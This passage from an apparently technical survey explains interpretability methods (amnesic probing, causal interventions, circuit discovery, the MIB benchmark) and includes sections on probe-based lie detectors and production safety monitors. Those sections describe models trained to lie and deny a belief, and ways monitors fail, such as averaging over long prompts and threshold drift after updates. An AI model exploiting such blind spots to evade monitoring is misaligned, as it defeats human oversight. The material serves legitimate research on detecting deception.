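Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by making the model forget. The idea is the same as in ablation, except that they remove a concept instead of a neuron or a head. A linear probe with weights *w* responds only to how far the activation vector *h* points in the direction *w*, so they subtract that part:

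h_new = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The probe now gives the same output for every word, because w·h_new is always zero. This operation is a projection onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero.

One projection is rarely enough. In the earlier table of three neurons, a probe with an L1 penalty might use neurons 1 and 3 and ignore neuron 2, which is a copy of neuron 1. The projection lowers neuron 1 from 1 to 0.5 on "keys" but leaves neuron 2 at 1. A new probe can then subtract neuron 1 from neuron 2, which gives 0.5 for both plural words and 0 for both singular ones. Elazar and colleagues therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a new probe after each projection and stops when the latest one does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions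 change.

Removing many directions could harm a model regardless of what they represent. One control therefore removes the same number of random directions. A second control gives the model the correct labels back as extra input and retrains the step that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, losing the concept is enough to explain the damage.

They applied the method to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in its input, so its accuracy started at 94%.

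| Concept | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the concept | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 types | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 types | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
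| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes found phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after the information about those boundaries was removed. Across the six concepts, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the concept, although six concepts are too few to measure a correlation well.

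The best evidence of use is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with under 5 for random directions, and giving the labels back raised it to 97%. The evidence for grammatical relations is thin, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that they are important too. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. When the researchers hid the word from BERT and repeated the test, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed the grammatical directions or random ones, so by their own rule this test gives no evidence of use.

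Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. BERT then had to guess the word from context, as it does in training, and its accuracy was 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing information about where phrases start lowered this to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than removing random directions did. Whether a model uses a concept can therefore depend on the task. Phrase boundaries may help somewhat when the model has to guess a word, even if they don't help when it can see the word.

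An average over all words also hides large differences between parts of speech. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT then often put a noun or verb where a grammatical word belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and".

The layer where a probe reads a concept most accurately is not always the layer where the concept matters most. In the same hidden-word setting, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the network.

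INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes recover the concept from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. If removal has no effect, the model may not need the concept, or later layers may have recovered it. A large effect is also ambiguous, because the removed directions may encode other properties that tend to occur with the concept.

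### Flipping a concept instead

A researcher can also replace a concept with its opposite, for example by making the activations encode a singular subject instead of a plural one. AlterRep does this with the same probes as INLP, but pushes the vector across each probe's boundary instead of removing the direction. Other methods train a small nonlinear probe, then adjust the activations within a fixed limit until the probe predicts the opposite label.

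Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure whether such methods change what they are supposed to change. Completeness is the degree to which the intervention transforms the target concept, and selectivity is the degree to which it leaves other concepts alone. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measure.) To measure both, Canby and colleagues train separate "validation" probes on different data and apply them before and after the intervention:

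completeness of a flip = 1 − d(P, P*)

completeness of a removal = 1 − d(P, P*) · k / (k − 1)

selectivity = 1 − d(Q_after, Q_before) / m

*P* is the validation probe's output for the target concept after the intervention, and *P\** is the ideal output. If the intervention flips the label, the ideal output is certainty about the new label, and if it removes the concept, the ideal output is equal probability for all *k* labels. *Q* is the output for another concept. The distance *d* between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, and *m* is the largest possible distance, which keeps selectivity between 0 and 1.

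Suppose a researcher tries to remove the subject's grammatical number, but the validation probe still assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9. The ideal is 0.5, so the distance is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 0.4 · 2 = 0.2. If the same intervention moves the probability that the nearest noun is plural from 0.8 to 0.6, then *m* is 0.8 and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness. Canby and colleagues therefore define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low.

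The table compares six methods tested on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys", followed by a hidden verb. The target concept was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the other concept was whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") was singular or plural. The results are for the last layer, with each method at the strength that made it most reliable.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
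|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Flip, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Flip, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Flip, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Flip, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The removal methods were the most selective but did not reach high completeness at any strength. The methods that flip the concept were more complete and more reliable. The nonlinear flipping methods did best in layers 1 to 9, perhaps because BERT encodes number less linearly there. AlterRep did best only in the last three layers.

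INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, yet there is a large gap between them. One possible explanation is that the completeness measure doesn't suit removal. Every English sentence has a singular or plural subject, so the validation probes were never trained on a vector without grammatical number, and their output for one may be arbitrary. Canby and colleagues think this problem is inherent in the idea of removing a concept. It also means that a low completeness score doesn't prove that the information is still there.

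BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and flipping its encoding of number with AlterRep brought this close to zero at most intervention strengths. This is good evidence that the last layer's encoding of number determines the verb form, but the intervention was not perfectly selective, so some of the effect may come from elsewhere.

These results suggest that when removing a property has no effect, the finding is harder to trust than when removal has one. For example, removing phrase boundaries had little effect on BERT's predictions. The scores above may not apply directly to that experiment, because Elazar and colleagues ran INLP until linear probes failed, while the scores come from the setting with the best balance. Flipping the phrase-boundary information would be a useful second test, since a model that uses the boundaries should change its predictions when they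 move.

### Probes for lying

A monitor is a detector that runs while people use a model and raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Using a probe as a monitor adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic is also interested in monitors that read activations because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. A monitor that reads only text may miss that thinking.

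The relevant evidence for a monitor is the share of bad cases it catches and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

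They then tested a probe of this design on many more models. The probe learns to distinguish a model's activations on ready-made factual statements after an instruction to be honest from its activations on statements after an instruction to deceive. At run time, it averages its score over the words of an answer. They also built a probe called Did-You-Lie, for which the model is asked whether it lied and the probe reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".

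In their first set of tests, Cooney and colleagues had 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters answer trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. Both probes tended to do better on more capable models.

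A monitor would also have to catch lies that come from a model's training, with no instruction in the prompt. To test this, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One acts on the belief that the user is female, using the feminine "allée" when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. Checking that a model acts on the belief it denies is necessary because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may believe it, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

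| Probe | Test | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | Prompted lies | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Goldowsky-Dill design | Trained lies | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | Prompted lies | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Did-You-Lie | Trained lies | 0.65 | 0.75 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. The older probe has an AUROC of 0.75, so it ranks most pairs correctly, even though its classifications are close to guessing. Much of its failure therefore seems to come from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary answers.

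Training was not the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues put the instructions about the user's gender in the prompt of an untrained model, the older probe was still close to chance, so it apparently doesn't detect this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that its drop came from the training. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but might help as one tool among several in an audit.

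The choice of training examples also matters for monitors. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception, and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. One was trained on simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, and others on models' own lies. Some of the probes that their developers call deception probes are in effect lie detectors, because their training examples don't distinguish an intention to deceive from a false statement. Testing these probes on similar examples would not reveal this, even if they were accurate.

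### Monitors in production

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained their main probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on very long prompts that combined requests with large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

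| Monitor | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Probe with a sliding window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

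The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, which dilutes the information even though it is still in the activations. Suppose a prompt contains 100 harmful tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. If the prompt has 200 tokens, the average is 2. If it has 900,000, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful tokens.

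An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this didn't help enough. Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe that averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, since a longer text offers more chances for an accidental high score. Another design that takes a maximum flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

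When harmful prompts are rare, even a probe with a low false alarm rate can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one in 10,000 short prompts is harmful. Out of a million prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 7,000 harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the probe's result only in clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. One combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

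Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its Claude models. In 2025, it reported on its Alignment Science blog that a monitor reusing the model's own activations, with only one extra layer of computation, slightly outperformed a separate classifier that adds about 25% to the computation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a linear probe now screens every exchange for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a more powerful classifier. In one month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than its predecessor, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation. The first probe can flag a much larger share of harmless queries, because a flag only sends the exchange to the second stage.

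### When the model changes under the probe

Updating a model changes its activations, but the developer may keep the old probe and threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the consequences for 16 updates of public models. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. In one case, the share flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after the update. AUROC, which measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase.

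This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more of the harmless prompts cross the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false alarm rate from 1% to about 15%.

In the first half of the study, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second half, it doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in another. The halves used different kinds of update and different prompt formats, so it isn't clear which made the difference. Shire and Kim then ran the harmless prompts they had used to set the original threshold through the updated model and chose a new threshold. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the first half. Resetting the threshold this way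 needs no new labels, but it restores only the false alarm rate. A developer still has to test the probe on harmful prompts to find out whether it still catches them.

Smaller technical changes matter less. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes and varied the numerical precision and the number of inputs the model processed together. Overall accuracy was stable, but changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as could be seen from the accuracy figures. While the model was writing text, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly in cases where the model had written different words. The rate was 12.9% in those cases and at most 0.15% where the words were the same.

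### Useful without an explanation

Using a probe as a monitor does not require a causal claim. The probe can flag harmful requests even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads. The probe may also detect a property that is only correlated with harmfulness, which is acceptable as long as the correlation lasts. The developer needs to know the probe's error rates on realistic data and whether they hold when the data or the model changes.

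A probe's score doesn't show why the model behaved as it did, or even which property the probe responded to. The linear probe for Gemini flagged 11.4% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as how a well-known breach happened, but only 1.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. It evidently responds partly to the topic. The weakness isn't specific to probes, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, flagged 14.1% of the cybersecurity questions and 0.3% of the ordinary prompts.

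Anthropic describes the activations its probes use as something like Claude's "gut intuitions" that a request seems harmful. The detection results fit this description but don't prove it, because a probe could detect harmful requests just as well from signs of dangerous subject matter that don't affect Claude's decision to answer or refuse. To find out whether the activations affect that decision, a researcher would have to change them along the probe's direction and see whether the decision changed. A developer who hopes to make a model more honest by subtracting a lie detector's direction needs the same experiment, because removing a direction that is only correlated with lying might not make the model more truthful.

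## Studies that apply several methods to the same network

Interventions, masks and probes can disagree about redundant neurons, and also about neurons that nothing reads. Suppose a toy network has three neurons, A, B and C, which each have the value 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. The output depends on A and B, and nothing reads C:

output = min(1, A + B)

An output of 1 means that the network continues with "are", and 0 means "is".

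| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set one neuron to 0 in a plural sentence | still "are" | still "are" | still "are" |
| Set one neuron to 1 in a singular sentence | "are" | "are" | still "is" |
| Probe on one neuron | 100% accurate | 100% accurate | 100% accurate |
| L0 mask | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| L2 mask with a small penalty | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0 |

Removing A, B or C alone suggests that none of them matters, but removing A and B together makes the network answer "is". A probe succeeds on all three neurons, including C, which has no influence on the output. Both masks drop C. As in the earlier example of two interchangeable neurons, the L0 mask also drops either A or B, chosen arbitrarily, while the L2 mask keeps half of each, since 0.5 + 0.5 is enough for an output of 1.

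### Grammatical number in one LSTM

Comparisons are harder to judge in real networks, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. One of the best documented cases is an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units each, which Gulordava and colleagues released in 2018. Between 2018 and 2021, three studies used a probe, ablation and a learned mask to find out how it matches verbs to their subjects.

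An LSTM reads one word at a time, and each of its units has a memory cell that it updates at every word:

new cell value = f · (old cell value) + i · (candidate value)

The forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* are numbers between 0 and 1. A unit with *f* = 1 and *i* = 0 keeps its old value, whatever the next word is.

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict whether the verb was singular or plural from the activations, memory cells and gates of each layer. The probe on the second layer's memory cells was 91% accurate on sentences where the model chose the correct verb form, and 65% accurate where the model chose the wrong one. For the first layer, the figures were 76% and 58%.

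They also trained a separate probe for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. Probes trained at the subject did poorly on later words, while probes trained on the words between subject and verb worked at each other's positions. The network apparently encodes number differently at the subject than on the words between subject and verb. In sentences that the network later got wrong, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

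To test whether the network uses this information, they paused it after the subject, changed its activations and memory cells slightly so that the probes' predictions moved towards the correct answer, and let it read on. The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same structure. The first increase is weaker evidence because it comes from only three more correct answers out of 41, compared with 18 more out of 369 for the nonsense sentences. The directions that the probes read seem to affect the verb, but this experiment doesn't show which units are responsible.

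In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for those units by setting each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units in the second layer, where the probes had also worked best, had an exceptional effect. The table shows how often the model preferred the correct verb form, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

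| Example | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. In easy sentences like the first, no single unit made much difference because of redundancy, as in the toy network. When Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the whole network without these two units, it could still decode the subject's number for several words, but once another noun appeared it gave that noun's number instead. They identified ten second-layer units that encode the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences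 significantly more than removing random groups of ten. Unlike A and B in the toy network, these units aren't full substitutes for 776 and 988, because they lose the subject's number when another noun appears.

Lakretz and colleagues also wanted to know how units 776 and 988 keep their values when other nouns come between the subject and the verb. They used a probe with an L2 penalty to predict how deeply each word is nested in the sentence's structure. Since correlated units can make probe weights misleading, they then removed the units with the largest weights as a group, which lowered accuracy on most types of sentence with such nouns. One of these units, 1150, is active from the subject to the verb. Its connections to 776 and 988 push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, which makes them hold their values. Unit 1150 would have been one of several candidates if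 they had used only the probe.

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, then trained a mask on the same network. The lead author had also developed DiffMask, but this mask selects units to overwrite instead of inputs to keep:

h_new = (1 − m) · h + m · b

Here *m* is 1 for the selected units, and *b* contains replacement values that the method learns together with the mask. Training searches for a small set of units whose replacement makes the other verb form more probable than the original, and an extra term penalizes changes to the model's other predictions.

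Overwriting about 5 of the 1,300 units only at the subject switched the verb between singular and plural in 88.8% of cases. Five newly trained copies of the network gave almost the same result. Overwriting units at every word switched the verb in 99.3% of cases and required only 3.3 units on average, but it disturbed the network's other predictions more. The table compares the units each method picked out.

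| Unit | Removed alone | Mask applied at every word (25 runs) | Mask applied only at the subject (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 776 | large effect with plural subjects | 100% of runs | never |
| 988 | large effect with singular subjects | 44% | never |
| 79 and 498 | no exceptional effect | 100% | 100% |
| 630 | no exceptional effect | 56% | 100% |
| 93 | no exceptional effect | never | 100% |

The mask applied at every word is the closest to what Lakretz and colleagues did, yet it selected unit 988 in fewer than half of the runs, probably because the number of units was limited. Lakretz and colleagues had found an unusually strong connection from unit 776 to unit 988, so overwriting 776 is likely to change 988 as well, and including both would often be unnecessary.

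Units 79 and 498 appeared in every run, although neither had stood out when removed alone. De Cao and colleagues see this as evidence that testing units one at a time misses some that matter. But the learned values may change the verb through these units even though the intact network doesn't rely on them to choose it. Setting both to zero, with unit 776 intact and with it removed, would help to settle the question.

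The mask applied only at the subject selected only units in the first layer and never selected units 776 or 988. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the selected units start the process of storing the number and that other units then hold it. This fits the earlier probing result that the encoding changes after the subject.

### Six rankings of the same neurons

Methods from the same family can also disagree. Fan and colleagues compared six methods for ranking neurons by how well they encode a concept, using BERT and two similar models. Since nobody knows which neurons are the right ones, they scored each ranking by whether its top neurons were also near the top of the other rankings.

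In BERT, the difference of means shared up to 66% of its top neurons with the elastic-net probe and up to 55% with the L1 probe, and those two probes shared up to 64% with each other. The L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method. Random selections shared less than 3%. Correlated neurons could explain the L2 result, because the L2 probe's top group may contain many neurons with the same information.

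The L2 probe came near the bottom of the vote, but its neurons were the best for training a new classifier. With 100 of them, the classifier was 98% accurate on parts of speech, compared with 96% for neurons from either the L1 probe or the difference of means. This doesn't prove that the L2 ranking is better, because the 100 random neurons mentioned earlier reached 92%.

Agreement between methods isn't proof either. The L1 and elastic-net probes are so similar that they are almost certain to agree. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outweigh the rest and that a method that finds something new will get a low score. More fundamentally, all six methods compare activations with labels, and none measures the effect on the output. In the toy network, none could distinguish C, which the rest of the network doesn't use, from A and B.

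### Circuit probing

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, combine a mask, a probe and an ablation in one method. They first choose a variable that the network might compute, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. They then train a mask over the neurons of one attention or feed-forward block, so that the block's output vectors are close together for inputs with the same value of the variable and far apart for inputs with different values. An L0 penalty keeps the number of selected neurons small. To check the result, they take one output vector for each value as a reference and classify new inputs by the nearest reference. They then remove the selected neurons from the full network and measure how much its performance drops.

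Most of their experiments use small transformers trained on arithmetic, where it is possible to work out which intermediate results the task needs. One network learned to calculate

(a² + b) mod 113

which is the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. This requires a² but not b². Linear and nonlinear probes could nevertheless predict b² with 100% accuracy, because a probe that can recognise *b* can simply learn the square of each number. Circuit probing reached only 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from a block that doesn't compute b². The chance level is so high because each square comes from two numbers. For example, 5 and 108 both give 25. If the block represents only *b* and the reference for 25 comes from the number 5, the classifier will be right about 5 and wrong about 108.

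Lepori and colleagues also tried erasing b² with a newer method related to INLP, which lowered the network's accuracy. Anything that identifies *b* also reveals b², so erasing b² means erasing *b*, which the task requires. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't suggest that the network uses b², although such a drop normally would. Circuit probing and a version of DAS, the method that patches learned directions, both indicated that b² has no effect on the output.

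The ablation step of circuit probing can mislead in the same way. Removing the neurons the mask selected for b² ruined the network's performance, although these neurons did not compute b². An ablation is therefore hard to interpret unless the selected neurons have first passed the classification test.

The methods also led to different conclusions about how the network learned. Linear probes could predict a² almost from the start of training. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, but the network became nearly perfect on new examples only around epoch 17,500. The network had apparently built the part that computes a² well before its test results suddenly improved.

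Another network learned two tasks that share one intermediate result, and each task also needs a second result that the other doesn't use. The table shows the network's accuracy after different kinds of removal.

| What they removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for the shared result | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Neurons for task 1's own result | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Neurons for task 2's own result | 48% | 4.8% |
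| All linear information about task 1's own result | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| All linear information about task 2's own result | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Removing neurons showed that the two tasks use partly separate mechanisms, although removing the neurons for one task still badly impaired the other. Erasing information ruined both tasks every time.

Lepori and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, using phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". Most attention blocks passed the classification test for whether the subject was singular or plural, but ablation gave the clearest result in layer 6. Removing the selected neurons there made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while removing random groups of the same size made no difference. They found no such circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, but they warn that the method can't prove that a computation is absent.

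### Comparing methods on a common benchmark

Each of these studies used its own network, task and measure of success. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced *MIB*, a shared benchmark with hidden test data and public leaderboards. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, on tasks such as choosing the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track tests whether a method can find the circuit behind a behaviour, and the other tests whether it can find where a model stores a particular variable.

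In the circuit track, a method scores the model's parts, usually the connections between heads and feed-forward blocks. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1% of connections, the top 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and gives everything else the value it has on an altered input. For each size, it calculates the faithfulness

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where *m* is the score of the right answer minus the score of the answer to the altered input. Suppose this gap is 4 in the full model and −2 when the benchmark keeps nothing. A circuit with a gap of 1 has a faithfulness of 0.5. A circuit with a gap of 7 has a faithfulness of 1.5, because it leaves out parts that work against the right answer. Two measures summarise the results over all sizes:

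CPR = area under the curve of *f*

CMD = area between the curve and the line f = 1

A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.5 improves CPR, where higher is better, but worsens CMD, where lower is better, because it counts as 0.5 away from the full model. CPR suits a researcher who wants to find the parts that help with a task, while CMD suits one who wants to explain the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

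The table gives CMD for settings where both exact patching and a learned mask were practical. The last column is for a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and gives the AUROC for how well each method's scores separate that circuit's connections from the rest (higher is better).

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUROC) |
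|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
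| Comparing vectors without intervening | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The methods that intervene or use gradients are almost tied on names in GPT-2 small, one of the most studied cases in the field. The differences are larger in the other columns. Exact patching did much worse on Qwen than the gradient methods that approximate it, and it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they had to use fewer examples, and it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

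The best method over the whole benchmark in 2025 was attribution patching with gradients averaged over five steps between the altered input and the original. Mask learning, which evaluates many connections together, did well on the names task and the known circuit but fell behind on multiple choice, and it needed too much memory for the larger models.

A shared task later that year invited other researchers to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining methods worked well. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started a learned mask over connections from attribution scores. On names in GPT-2 small, this mask had a CPR of 2.37, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for the best attribution method. Averaging the mask with three kinds of attribution raised the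 score to 2.43.

In another paper with the same main title, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) calculated attribution scores on many random samples of the data and dropped connections whose scores changed sign between samples. Their circuits had some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 on names with Qwen. But on multiple choice with Llama, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall and that the best one seems to depend on the measure.

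Gradient methods have kept improving. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) changes how gradients pass through the nonlinear parts of a model, and reports the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama and the second best on the other two. Zhang and Wang tested their curvature correction on six combinations of model and task and found substantial but uneven gains. The main exception was the names task in Gemma. On a number-comparison task in GPT-2, the correction also raised the overlap with exact patching's top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. But exact patching's results on the benchmark suggest that matching it closely doesn't guarantee a good circuit.

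### A mask that ranks every part

In 2026, a learned mask took the lead in the circuit track by a wide margin. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train one mask for all circuit sizes. Each part of the model has a learned score *s*. At every training step, the method draws a random number *k* of parts to keep and sets each mask value to

m = σ(s + c)

where σ is the sigmoid and the constant *c* makes the mask values add up to *k*. With three parts that score 2, 0 and −2, the values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. The order of the parts is the same for every *k*, so one training run produces a complete ranking, and there is no sparsity penalty to tune. Two older mask methods need separate training for different circuit sizes, which costs about 50 times as much.

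Their method had an average CPR of 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it was ahead on every combination of model and task. A circuit that behaves exactly like the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. The training rewards this because it maximises the gap between the two answers. The same circuits must have an average CMD of at least about 4.6, which is far worse than random scores. They therefore show well which parts promote an answer, but they reproduce the model's behaviour poorly.

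Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because it has no upper limit and depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random ranking gains about 0.25 because faithfulness must reach 1 when the circuit includes everything. They propose compactness, a measure that counts how often a circuit favours the right answer over the wrong one and gives more weight to small circuits. Exaggerating the gap between the two answers doesn't improve this score.

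### Finding where a model stores a variable

In the benchmark's other track, researchers propose an algorithm that the model might follow, and a method has to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For two-digit addition, the variable is the 1 that people carry from the ones to the tens. There is a 1 to carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47, so patching this variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of patches that have the predicted effect.

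The table shows results for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 68 (80) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Patching the whole vector | 53 (62) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |

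DAS usually ranked first, which isn't surprising because it was the only method that learned its directions from the proposed algorithm. Masks over ordinary neurons did about as well as masks over sparse autoencoder features, or better, even though sparse autoencoders are meant to provide more meaningful units. No method reliably found the carried 1. The models may add in some other way, or they may store the carried 1 in a form that these methods can't isolate.

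In the shared task, adding a nonlinear step to DAS raised the average score for continents from 75 to 84 but didn't help with the carried 1. Arad and colleagues warn that, like a flexible probe, such a method might learn to compute the variable itself rather than find it in the network.

### Why the results agree or conflict

The three families agree most when a network relies on one part that nothing else can replace. For example, unit 776 in the LSTM encodes the subject's grammatical number. Removing it ruins the network's performance on the harder sentences with plural subjects, and the mask applied at every word selected it in every run.

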